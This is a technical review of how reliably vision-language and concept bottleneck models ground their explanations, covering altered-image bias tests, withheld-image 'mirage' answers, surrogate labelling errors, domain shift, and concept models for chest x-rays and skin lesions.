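*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind described here, run on multimodal language models. Vo and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" People checked the edited photographs and discarded unclear ones. The five main models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered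 every question about 66 unaltered images correctly. The next table shows the average accuracy on the test images for these models and for GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues added later.

| Subject | Alteration | Five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Logos | Extra or missing stripes, circles or points | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 25.8% |
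| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 84.7% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 18.2% |
| Optical illusions | Original and reversed versions | 50.9% | 48.5% |

GPT-5's figure for game boards is probably a copying error. Before rounding, it is identical to the figure for grids, and it doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 168 answers.

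The five models' average accuracy is 17.05%, or about 11% without the illusions, which raise it because they use yes/no questions and include unaltered pictures. Low accuracy could simply mean that the models count badly, so Vo and colleagues also report a bias rate, the share of answers that match the familiar but wrong answer. It was 75.7% over all seven subjects. For animals, 94% of the wrong answers gave the normal number of legs. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so no model could have memorised them, but the models still tended to give the answer that the surrounding cells suggested. Context within the picture can therefore override a detail, just as memory can.

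A yes/no question is closer to what a concept explanation claims. Vo and colleagues asked the five models questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were always right about the original pictures but right only 25% of the time about the altered ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Vo and colleagues then ran the opposite test, removing the background and keeping the altered part. Average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the bias rate fell from 76% to 35%. The background evidently prompts the familiar answer. But the bias rate fell by about 41 points while accuracy rose by only 21, so the models replaced many of the familiar answers with other wrong ones. The bias rate alone would therefore overstate how well the models did.

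Vo and colleagues studied whether the detail is lost in the image encoder or ignored afterwards in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. They trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output to separate four-legged from five-legged animals, and it was right 95% of the time. The full model was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and answered "4" for over 99% of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects.

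That is plausible, but the classifier had thousands of training images and may partly have learned to detect traces of editing, because an image generator had added the fifth leg. Editing the control images too, without changing the number of legs, would have ruled this out. The full model also got only 66% right when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five, so part of its problem is weak counting.

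Changing the prompt helped a little. Telling the five models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from what is visible raised their accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7 points. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered it by 4.5 points. GPT-4.1 improved from 10% to 61% on animals when it received labelled examples and a hint that the number of legs was unusual, but the hint reveals much of what the test is meant to measure. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025), however, reports that directing two open models, Qwen 2.5 VL and Kimi-VL, to specific areas of the image can remove the learned bias.

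If a model fails only because it doesn't notice the change, showing it the original picture as well should help. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested this with original and altered images side by side. Averaged over five domains, accuracy rose by 7.8 points for GPT-5 and 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4. In the existence domain, which is the closest to concept explanations, GPT-5 was right about 58% of the time with only the altered image, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 62%. Adding the original raised GPT-5 to 65% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4 to 54%.

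The main objection to these tests is that five-legged pumas don't exist, so a model that assumes four legs will almost always be right. That assumption, like inferring a hidden belly, is reasonable for many uses but not for an explanation that someone is checking for exceptions. People can also answer correctly when pictures are unnatural. In a time-limited test, they scored between about 45% and 96%, and they counted the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds. A milder change, such as giving a bird the belly colour of a related species, would be more informative for concept explanations.

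### Withholding the image

If a model describes a yellow belly without receiving an image, the description must come from the text and what the model learned in training. This test requires no heat map, mask or editing tool.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models 200 questions about images they were never given, in 20 categories including scenes, art, geography and science. An answer counted as a "mirage" if it described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants gave such answers more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions developers commonly add when evaluating such models, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details included licence plates and expiry dates.

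Asadi and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks without their images. On average, four models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy across six benchmarks, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. That figure overstates the role of text, because guessing also earns points. The effect of guessing is clear on MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 college-level questions with four options each. Its makers had tried to remove questions that text-only models can answer. The last column below subtracts the 25% expected from guessing from both accuracies, then divides the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them.

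| Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

These models can answer many questions without the image, so passing such a benchmark is weak evidence that a model can see. But they also use the image when they have it, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never do. Failing the withheld-image test therefore does not prove that a model ignores pictures. Comparing the concepts a model lists with and without the photograph would be a more informative way to judge an explanation. If the model lists the same concepts for a bird seen from behind as it does with no photograph, the photograph contributed nothing to the list.

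The proposed remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. This left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell to 67.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 72.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly changed. But lucky guesses inflate the number of deletions. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would answer correctly on 58% of the questions, compared with the 75% that B-Clean deleted. Many of the deleted questions may therefore have been valid tests of vision.

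The wording of the prompt affects how well a model answers without the image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse in 23 categories of MMMU-Pro, and better in five, than when they removed the image without saying so. They infer that the model works in two modes. A simpler possibility is that it makes less effort when told to guess. Either way, a test that announces the missing image will underestimate how often a model can answer without it.

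Studies differ in whether the prompt still mentions the image after it is removed. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, leaves the prompt unchanged. It also runs the opposite control, keeping the image and removing the question, to detect answer options that reveal the correct answer on their own. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) removes every mention of the missing input from the prompt in most of its tests. Keeping the mention tests whether a model detects that an image is missing, while removing it tests how much the remaining input supports the answer. The second test is fairer if the aim is to find out where an explanation comes from.

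A bottleneck model built on CLIP cannot run without an image, so the closest test to removing the image is replacing it with a blank or unrelated one. The choice of replacement can change the results. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) compared these conditions in a task about possessive words. GPT-4o was right 70% of the time with no image, 63% with an empty image and 27% with an unrelated image. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose across the same conditions, from 39% to 42% to 48%. An unrelated picture adds misleading evidence as well as removing the real evidence, so GPT-4o's fall suggests that it was using the picture. Results are best reported separately for each condition.

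### Do newer models still fail?

GPT-5 did better than the earlier models on altered images, averaging 31%, but its lead on chess pieces almost disappeared on animal legs. Grok-4, from the same generation, averaged 18%. Among the open models that Vo and colleagues tested, the larger version of Qwen2.5-VL had a higher bias rate (68%) than the smaller one (53%), and the two versions of Pixtral showed the same pattern. Asadi and colleagues observed that, when the image is missing, the newest version of a model can have a higher mirage rate than its predecessors.

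Training on the right task seems to matter more than general ability. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to count by pointing at objects, answered correctly for 74% of the altered animals but for none of the patterned grids. So the failure is not inherent to this type of model.

Newer models have replaced all those named here, and some may do much better, as GPT-5 did on chess. That improvement also shows why an average over subjects is a poor guide to any one of them. To find out whether a new model uses the belly in the image when it names the belly's colour, a developer would have to test it on images in which the belly has been altered.

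## How do labelling errors and a change of domain enter a trained explanation?

Masking or repainting a belly can show that a score doesn't depend on it, but not how that fault arose in training. Schmalwasser and colleagues, who found that random concepts classified images about as well as meaningful ones, trace such faults to where developers get the concept labels and which images they use to teach the model the concepts.

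They study models in which the backbone stays fixed and a single layer, the concept projection, turns its features into concept scores. The projection is faithful by their definition if its weights *θ* minimise

*J**(*θ*) = E[*L*(*π*_θ(*f(x)*), *c**(*x*))],

where *f(x)* are the backbone's features for an image *x* from the classifier's own task, *π*_θ turns them into concept scores, *c** gives the true concept labels and *L* is the loss. In other words, no other weights would give a lower average error on the task's images.

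Faithfulness by this definition depends on the backbone. If the backbone's features contain little information about bellies, even the best possible layer will score bellies badly and still count as faithful. Faithfulness also depends on what the true labels describe. If they describe the species, as they do after Koh and colleagues' majority vote, a layer that predicts a yellow belly for a bird photographed from behind can be fully faithful by this definition.

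Developers rarely have true concept labels for their own images. They can have another model label the images, or learn the concepts from a different dataset that already has labels.

### Which labelling errors average out?

A surrogate label is a concept label that another model produces instead of a human annotator. Debole and colleagues warn that training on such labels may pass the labelling model's hallucinations and shortcuts on to the new classifier. Schmalwasser and colleagues work out which errors reach the new classifier.

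For common losses such as squared error and cross-entropy, the slope of the loss is proportional to the average of (score − label) × feature. Training on surrogate labels *c̃* stops when this average is zero for every concept and every feature. The error against the true labels is (score − surrogate label) + (surrogate label − true label). The first part contributes nothing once training has finished, so the remaining slope of the true loss is

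∇*J** ∝ E[(*c̃*(*x*) − *c**(*x*)) *f(x)*].

The layer is faithful despite any wrong labels if the labelling errors are uncorrelated with the features. Otherwise, different weights would match the true labels better.

Their example is a model that labels "boat" wherever it detects water. Suppose there are 400 photographs in four equal groups, and the backbone has one feature for boats and one for water. One labeller makes 25 random mistakes in each group. Another labels every boat correctly but also gives the label "boat" to all 100 photographs of water without a boat. The invented numbers below include the scores a linear layer would learn by least squares.

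| Photographs | Random errors: labelled "boat" | Random errors: learned score | Water errors: labelled "boat" | Water errors: learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 75 | 0.75 | 100 | 1.25 |
| Boat on land | 75 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Water, no boat | 25 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both labellers are wrong about 100 photographs. With random errors, a threshold of 0.5 still separates boats from everything else. With water errors, empty water gets the same score as a boat on land. More photographs would not help, because the labeller would repeat the mistake. The average of error × water feature is 0 for the random labeller and 100/400 = 0.25 for the one with water errors.

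Random flips do not strictly satisfy the condition either. They remove labels from boats, so the average of error × boat feature is −50/400, or −0.125. The flips pull the scores towards the middle, to 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0, so the scores no longer minimise the true loss. But the layer still ranks images correctly, and in that sense random errors average out.

Random misses can harm a yes/no answer more than a ranking. If a labeller overlooks 60% of boats at random and makes no other mistakes, the average label for a boat is 0.4. A model that learns this average would never report a boat at a threshold of 0.5, although it would still give boats the highest scores.

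Random errors also make concepts harder to learn from limited data. Flipping 25% of the labels halves the difference between the average label with and without the concept, and flipping 40% leaves a fifth of it. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that when 10% to 40% of training labels were flipped, class accuracy and concept AUC under the usual cross-entropy loss fell significantly on every dataset except AwA2, the animal dataset. The theory assumes a linear layer on fixed features that reaches the minimum of its expected loss. A network that also trains its backbone, or is trained on few images, may memorise some of the wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

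### Learning a concept from another dataset

Labels from another dataset can be correct and still produce a bad concept score. A layer that learned "striped" from pictures of fabric may not recognise stripes on an animal. This is a covariate shift, where the kind of image changes but the meaning of the concept stays the same.

Schmalwasser and colleagues use a standard bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

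task error ≤ auxiliary error + ½ *d* + *λ*.

The auxiliary error is the layer's error on the dataset used to train it on the concept. The divergence *d* measures how differently concept layers can behave on the two datasets. It is twice the largest change in the rate at which any two layers disagree when moving from one dataset to the other. The last term, *λ*, is the lowest combined error that a single layer can achieve on both datasets.

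Computing *d* exactly is impractical, so they estimate it by training a linear classifier to tell from the backbone's features which dataset an image belongs to. If this classifier has an error rate of *ε*, the estimate is

*d* ≈ 2(1 − 2*ε*).

The divergence is 0 if the classifier can only guess (*ε* = 0.5) and 2 if it never makes a mistake. The estimate needs no concept labels for the task's images, so a developer can compute it when another dataset is needed to supply them.

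The bound is a weak guarantee. Even when *ε* is 0.25, half the divergence is 0.5, so the bound allows the layer to do no better than a coin toss. Many pairs of real datasets are probably much easier to tell apart. The estimate also responds to differences that may not affect the concept, such as the camera or the background. The estimate is more useful for choosing between auxiliary datasets than for certifying one.

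Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the estimate tracks the loss of accuracy. Its correlation with the actual error from changing datasets was above 0.9 on synthetic images and above 0.85 when they compared the standard bird photographs with Broden.

The bird experiment is less convincing than this correlation suggests. For each concept, the researchers took positive examples from one dataset and negative examples from the other. A layer can separate these examples by learning which dataset they came from. The divergence also measures how well the two datasets can be told apart, so this design may itself produce some of the correlation. The researchers chose it because a developer may have no positive examples from the task. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues usually took both kinds of example from a separate dataset, which avoids this problem.

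The researchers also treat *λ* as negligible because they assume that each concept means the same thing in both datasets. In the bird experiment, they matched "bill" to "beak", which seems safe, but they also matched "upperparts" to "body". A bird's belly is part of its body but not of its upperparts, so no single layer can be correct for both. A classifier that tells the datasets apart cannot detect this kind of mismatch.

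*Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) extends the same theory to the class predictions of concept-based models by adding concept terms to the bound. It notes that earlier work on concept bottleneck models had mostly tested changes of background, without analysing the error theoretically.

A layer can also learn more than the intended concept from its example images. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) compared the vectors that represent different concepts in an image classifier. The vectors most similar to the one for "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge", and many of the example images for "hedge" showed a hedge beside a path or road. When they restricted stripes to certain positions in the example images, the resulting vector depended on stripes in those positions. If every example of a yellow belly shows it in the centre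 of the picture, the score may also depend on where the belly is.

### A trained classifier can hide bad concept scores

To measure these effects on images with known concepts, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a dataset of coloured geometric shapes that Nicolson and colleagues built for testing explanation methods. Its simpler version has three colours, four shapes and three textures, which gives 36 combinations such as "red striped square". Schmalwasser's team trained a small backbone on images with several objects, froze it, and built concept models to classify images with only one object.

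They then compared two classifiers that receive the same concept scores. The learned classifier is trained on those scores, as in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The oracle classifier uses the best rule for the true concepts, just as a reader who takes the names literally would conclude that something red, striped and square is a red striped square. Guessing would be right 1 time in 36, or about 3%.

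| How the layer learned its concepts | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Oracle classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, several objects that all show the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True labels, several objects of which at least one shows it | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| True labels, out-of-domain images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
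| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP labels (Label-Free model) | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 labels (Label-Free model) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO labels (VLG-CBM) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned classifier was almost perfect every time because it could learn whatever the scores encoded. The layer was 98% accurate on the out-of-domain images, such as abstract patterns. A developer who checked the concepts on those images and the classes on the task would see accuracies of 98% and 100%, and could easily miss that the oracle was right only 21% of the time.

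The layer trained with random errors agreed with its own faulty labels only 75% of the time but with the true labels 98% of the time, so it had evidently learned the concepts despite the errors. This did not happen with CLIP's labels, and with Grounding DINO's labels the oracle was barely above chance. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe DINOv3, another model they used to compare images with text, as only marginally better than CLIP. That fits the concept accuracies, but DINOv3 improved the oracle accuracy considerably, from 54% to 78%.

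A leakage test would not have found the out-of-domain problem, because on one measure the layer with no concept errors leaked more (0.56) than the out-of-domain layer (0.41).

### How can concepts be 85% accurate and classes 4%?

Each image shows one object, so in the simpler version of Elements, three of the ten concepts are present and seven are absent. A layer that predicted all ten as absent would have a concept accuracy of 70% without identifying anything. An accuracy of 85% is only halfway from there to perfect, and a layer could reach it by getting all seven absent concepts right and detecting, on average, 1.5 of the three that are present. For rare concepts, Debole and colleagues use AUC instead of accuracy.

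Identifying the class also requires all three attributes. If a layer detected each present concept independently half the time, it would detect all three in only one in eight images.

This explains much of the gap, but not all. If the oracle guessed the attributes that such a layer missed, it would still be right about 28% of the time. The rest of the gap probably comes from the order of the scores. Concept accuracy counts each score as yes or no, while the oracle appears to use the numerical scores.

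Suppose a layer correctly gives positive scores to "green" and "circle" for a solid green circle, but gives stripes −1, spots −2 and solid −3. With a threshold of 0, nine of the ten concepts are right, all except "solid". But stripes have the highest texture score, so the oracle would output "green striped circle". If at least one attribute went wrong like this in nearly every image, the oracle's accuracy could be close to chance even with a concept accuracy of 85%.

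The opposite happened when the layer learned from images in which all the objects showed the concept. Its concept accuracy was 70%, the same as if it had reported every concept absent, yet the oracle was right 99% of the time. A layer that learned "red" from several red objects probably responds more weakly to a single one, so the correct colour would still score highest but fall below the threshold. CLIP's labels may have caused a similar problem, since a similarity score has no natural threshold for calling a concept present.

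A wrong order puts false concepts at the top of an explanation's list, while a wrong threshold can leave true concepts off it. AUC detects ordering errors only among images scored for the same concept, so it can miss a constant error in one concept's scores that puts "striped" ahead of "solid" in an image. Checking the few concepts that the explanation displays would detect both kinds of error.

### Can the correlation of errors identify the best labeller?

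In the theory, the harm comes from errors that are correlated with the features, so Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring that correlation as well as the size of the errors. For each concept, they compute the correlation between the labelling errors and each feature of the backbone, then average the absolute values. On Elements, the average over all concepts was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Lower is better, so they prefer Grounding DINO as the labeller by this criterion.

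The oracle results give the reverse order: 78% for DINOv3, 54% for CLIP and 4% for Grounding DINO. The correlation measure therefore ranks the labeller with the least usable concepts first. The three average correlations are also too close to provide much basis for a ranking.

Part of the problem may be that the measure penalises a missed concept too little. Suppose a detector never finds stripes. Its error is −1 when stripes are present and 0 when they are absent, so the errors correlate with each feature exactly as strongly as the stripes do. If no single feature correlates strongly with stripes, the average correlation will be low, even though the labels contain no information about stripes. The researchers report that Grounding DINO detected many of the concepts poorly, although it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly.

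A layer also combines many features, so weak correlations with each of them can add up to a large error. For random flips, Schmalwasser and colleagues found no significant correlations beyond the expected false positives. By the calculation for boats, however, flips should be correlated with any feature that tracks the concept. Perhaps no single feature tracked a concept closely enough for the correlation to be significant.

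Another proposed measure is the cosine similarity between a learned concept vector and a reference vector trained on true labels. A low similarity does not prove that a concept is wrong, because with many features, quite different vectors can separate the same images. The similarity was 0.02 for the layer trained with random errors, even though that layer was 98% accurate, and also 0.02 for the layer trained on Grounding DINO's labels.

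The correlation measure requires true labels for at least a sample of images. A developer with such a sample can also compare the concept scores with the labels directly, which seems more informative. The correlations still help show why a concept failed, for instance if "boat" errors rise with a feature that responds to water.

### What can coloured shapes show about photographs?

Elements lets us distinguish the quality of the concept scores from the classifier's ability to compensate for poor scores. In the standard version of the task, colours, shapes and textures can occur in any combination, so a model cannot infer the texture from the colour. The results show that a classifier can be perfect even when the concept scores it uses are almost useless if read literally.

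These results do not show how often this happens with photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's errors to the difference between the natural images it was trained on and geometric shapes on a white background. In Debole and colleagues' study, the detector's labels for birds agreed closely with the dataset's attributes, so an oracle accuracy of 4% does not predict the result for a bird classifier.

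The shapes in Elements, like the cartoon robots in Skirzyński and colleagues' benchmark, are a poor test of semantic association. The errors on Elements probably result more from unfamiliar images than from semantic association.

Schmalwasser and colleagues found significant correlations between labelling errors and features on real bird photographs, for all three labelling models and the 50 attributes they analysed. This suggests that systematic errors are not limited to synthetic images. But they counted every disagreement with the human labels as a model error, and the human labels also contain systematic errors.

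*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) reports less extreme results from a second synthetic test, Shapes3D, in which models look for a red pill in computer-generated scenes. *Language in a Bottle* and the Label-Free model both reached a concept AUC of 0.72, and VLG-CBM reached 0.68, where guessing would give 0.5. Debole and colleagues had reported 0.31 for the first two models, with the same class scores. The new values support the suspicion that the earlier ones were not areas under the ROC curve.

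A model trained on all the human labels reached 0.99, and one trained on 0.71% of them reached 0.92. On these scenes, models learned the concepts better from a small number of correct labels than from surrogate labels.

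## What goes wrong with concept explanations of medical images?

A blue-whitish veil is a hazy, bluish-white area over a mole that dermatologists treat as a possible sign of melanoma. In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave it as an example of a specialised concept that CLIP represents less reliably than everyday ones like "red" or "thorns". They learned their skin concepts from labelled images and used CLIP's phrase vectors only for ordinary photographs. Existing medical image-text models were trained on smaller datasets and were less competitive. The researchers hoped that better ones would make concept bottleneck models easier to use in specialised fields.

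Medical image-text models have since become better at telling diseases apart, but there is much less evidence that they detect the individual signs an explanation names. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, from May 2026, still describes it as difficult to verify that existing models connect their concepts to the correct visual evidence.

### How medical images and reports differ from web data

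Many medical signs are faint or small. Yalavarthi and Ratha (2024), in *Aligning Characteristic Descriptors with Images for Human-Expert-like Explainability*, explained both face matches and chest x-ray diagnoses with lists of descriptors. A general version of CLIP was good enough for faces, but they considered x-ray features too subtle for it and switched to a model trained on x-rays and radiologists' reports.

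Even the structure of common image networks may suit medical images less well than everyday photographs. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared linear classifiers trained on the outputs of randomly weighted networks with a classifier given a greyscale thumbnail 28 pixels wide. On everyday photographs, an untrained vision transformer was clearly better than the thumbnail (30.7% against 16.0%). On x-rays it was slightly worse (50.6% against 53.2%), and on skin lesions the two were level. A faint shadow on a lung would hardly be visible at 28 pixels, so the thumbnail classifier probably used coarser differences, such as brightness or framing. A concept score could depend on the same differences.

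Text paired with medical images is also scarce. The original CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, while MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest x-rays with reports, has 377,110 images. Yang and colleagues found no skin lesion dataset with text, so they used GPT-4V to write captions for 56,590 images. Radiologists could label the concepts directly, but *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) calls such labels expensive, slow to obtain and difficult to scale.

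Radiology reports have one advantage over web captions because radiologists often note what is absent. One report that Yang and colleagues reproduce includes the phrase "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax", meaning no fluid or air around the lungs. Such statements could teach a model to give an absent finding a low score.

But the same report contains information that the image cannot show. It begins with the patient's history ("Unresponsive. Evaluate for pneumonia."), lists earlier scans, and describes the windpipe's position as unchanged. A single x-ray can show where the windpipe is but not whether it has moved. A model trained on such reports may learn to associate "unchanged" with whatever is typical of patients who have had many scans, such as tubes or a portable x-ray taken in bed.

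Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 reduce each report to short findings before they trained their own version of CLIP. In this example, GPT-4 removed the history, but it kept "trachea unchanged" and dropped the statement about fluid and air. Extraction still raised the model's average accuracy over five datasets from 45.7% to 56.5% when the model classified x-rays directly from text prompts.

### Can the spread of CLIP's scores identify visible concepts?

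When GPT-3 describes skin diseases, it also writes about treatment, causes and how common they are. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, tried to filter out such phrases automatically. Their visual activation score for a concept *c* is the standard deviation of its CLIP similarity over a set of images *X*:

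*V(c)* = stdev { *φ(c, x)* : *x* in *X* }.

A visible property differs between images, so its score should too, while the concept "considered to be low-risk" should score about the same for every image. Kim and colleagues added this score to the criteria that *Language in a Bottle* uses to select concepts.

They tested it on HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 magnified images of skin lesions. The five lowest-scoring concepts were all non-visual, including "may not become apparent for years". Four of the five highest-scoring concepts described the appearance of a lesion, such as "dark brown or black mole with irregular borders". The fifth, "nose, ears, lips, and hands", names body parts that a magnified image of a lesion rarely shows. It probably comes from a sentence about where a disease tends to occur.

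The score is wrong in this way because CLIP's similarity can vary with the class alone. In the toy model of the yellow belly, the four scores have a standard deviation of 0.038, and a phrase with the same class terms but no visible evidence, such as "lives near water", would have one of 0.035. The filter can remove phrases that CLIP associates equally with every disease, but it is likely to keep a non-visual phrase that CLIP associates with only one.

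Kim and colleagues judged the filter by diagnostic accuracy, shown here for different numbers of labelled images per disease. They computed the visual activation score once on the skin images and once on ImageNet photographs.

| Labelled images per disease | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 36.5% | 44.9% | 44.5% | 43.0% | 58.5% | 80.8% |
| Filter, skin images | 53.2% | 45.4% | 47.4% | 46.1% | 61.4% | 81.0% |
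| Filter, ImageNet photographs | 48.5% | 46.2% | 50.3% | 56.8% | 62.1% | 80.9% |

The filter helped in every column, although the gain almost disappeared when all the labels were used. The results are noisy, since the model filtered on skin images did worse with two labelled images per disease than with one.

ImageNet photographs worked better than skin images in four of the six columns. Kim and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the method then needs no medical images. But photographs of dogs and cars cannot show whether a waxy surface is visible on a lesion. The score seems to measure how much CLIP's response to a phrase varies across images in general. This is useful for cleaning a concept list, but it does not show that a particular image contains the concept.

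Some concepts that survived the filter also mix appearance with diagnosis. For one correctly classified basal cell carcinoma, one of the top three concepts begins "a type of skin cancer that typically appears as a small, pearly-white". As with Menon and Vondrick's "lion, which has tawny or golden fur", the score could rise because of the colour or because of the class.

### Taking concepts from medical texts

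KnoBo, a concept bottleneck model by Yang and colleagues, takes its concepts from documents. It first searches PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, using the names of the diseases, and GPT-4 turns the retrieved passages into yes/no questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" Each new question becomes another search query, until there are 200 questions. The prompt limits GPT-4 to questions that someone could answer from the image, and GPT-4 checks this again before accepting a question.

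Two medical students reviewed 300 of the resulting concepts, 30 from each of five sets for x-rays and five for skin lesions. For each image type, GPT-4 had written one set without documents and the other four from different collections of texts. The students rated every concept from 1 to 4 for its relevance to diagnosis and for how well one could verify it from the image. Average relevance was between 3.67 and 3.93 in every set, but average verifiability was only between 2.70 and 3.33.

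Basing the concepts on medical texts did not consistently make them easier to verify. For x-rays, the set written without documents was rated the most verifiable (3.03), while the PubMed set was rated 2.77. For skin lesions, three of the four document-based sets were rated more verifiable than the set written without documents.

The students also sorted the failures into irrelevant, repetitive and "ungroundable" concepts. Ungroundable concepts are those that a single image cannot establish. One example for x-rays was "Can worsening consolidation be observed?" Consolidation is an area of lung filled with something other than air, and you need an earlier scan to see that it has worsened. For skin, the students listed a change in size over time, roughness "without pain", and a diameter above 6 mm. Diameter is a borderline case because some skin images include a scale, and GPT-4V used one to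 estimate a lesion's size in a caption.

Neither the instruction in the prompt nor GPT-4's check had excluded any of these questions, so a short review by people with medical training is worthwhile even after a language model has filtered the list. However, this review can't detect concept hallucinations, because the students judged the questions and not the scores for particular images.

### Training a detector for each concept

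KnoBo does not use CLIP similarities as concept scores. For each question *c*, it trains a separate "grounding function",

*P*(*c* | *x*) = *σ*(*f(x)* · *w*_c),

where *f(x)* are the backbone's features, *w*_c is a learned set of weights and *σ* converts the result to a probability. The labels come from a language model, Flan-T5, which reads 2,000 reports per question and decides whether each implies the concept. Half of these are the reports whose text is most similar to the question, and the other half are random. KnoBo keeps the 150 concepts that its grounding functions predict most accurately.

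These labels match the individual image much more closely than a list written from the name of a disease, because a radiologist looked at the image before writing the report. But each function learns what the report implies, which can include things the image does not show. Suppose that of 2,000 reports, 500 mention worsening consolidation, 300 mention stable consolidation and 1,200 mention none. A function that detected consolidation but not whether it had changed would still label "worsening consolidation" correctly 85% of the time. It could easily be accurate enough to be selected, which may be how this concept reached the students. For skin lesions, the functions learn from GPT-4V's captions, so the labels include any errors in those captions.

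Yang and colleagues compared the grounding functions with CLIP in two ways. In one, they used each to retrieve the three best-matching images for questions such as "Is there a visible enlargement of the heart?", and medical students judged the results. The grounding functions found more correct images. This is direct evidence about concepts, but the examples cover only four questions, and the highest-scoring images are usually the easiest ones.

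The second comparison replaced the full model's grounding functions with CLIP similarities. Diagnostic accuracy, averaged over ordinary and deliberately biased data, fell from 73.7% to 69.9% on x-rays and from 78.2% to 73.4% on skin lesions. Training with 100 reports per concept instead of 2,000 gave 72.1% on x-rays, which is encouraging for rarer kinds of image. However, diagnostic accuracy is only indirect evidence of better concept scores.

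### Confounded data

In the biased data, the training images pair each class with one group of patients, and the test images reverse the pairing. For example, all training images with one disease might come from women and all those with the other from men. A model that learned to recognise sex instead of disease would then get nearly every test image wrong. The next table compares KnoBo with an ordinary vision transformer and with *Language in a Bottle*, which used a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the same medical data. "Same" means the test images keep the training pairing.

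| Pairing | Transformer: same | Transformer: reversed | *Language in a Bottle*: same | *Language in a Bottle*: reversed | KnoBo: same | KnoBo: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray: sex | 97.0% | 30.9% | 91.4% | 51.3% | 88.6% | 78.6% |
| X-ray: age | 97.4% | 3.2% | 92.8% | 14.4% | 88.8% | 38.8% |
| X-ray: standing or lying | 99.7% | 2.7% | 98.0% | 24.3% | 95.7% | 45.3% |
| X-ray: source dataset | 99.9% | 0.1% | 98.4% | 14.9% | 91.6% | 52.3% |
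| Skin: hospital | 99.2% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 8.6% | 88.2% | 77.5% |
| Average of five x-ray tests | 96.7% | 17.0% | 93.5% | 34.8% | 89.7% | 58.8% |
| Average of five skin tests | 95.6% | 47.6% | 89.9% | 51.4% | 86.0% | 70.5% |

KnoBo was far more robust than the other two, though somewhat less accurate when the pairing stayed the same. But these tasks have two balanced classes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and KnoBo fell below that for age and position. Its predictions depend only on its concept scores, so those scores must contain information about age and position.

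That could be leakage, but some visible signs are more common in older people, so even scores faithful to the image would contain some information about age. One could separate the two explanations by comparing scores between young and old patients whose x-rays show the same signs.

It's also unclear how much of the robustness comes from the bottleneck. Yang and colleagues also trained a model's backbone on the same concept labels, then classified directly from its features, without a bottleneck. This model averaged 55.1% on the reversed x-rays, compared with 30.7% for a linear classifier without concept training and 58.8% for KnoBo. Training on concepts therefore accounted for most of the gain on x-rays. On skin lesions, this model reached only 59.1%, so the bottleneck and KnoBo's other constraints mattered more there.

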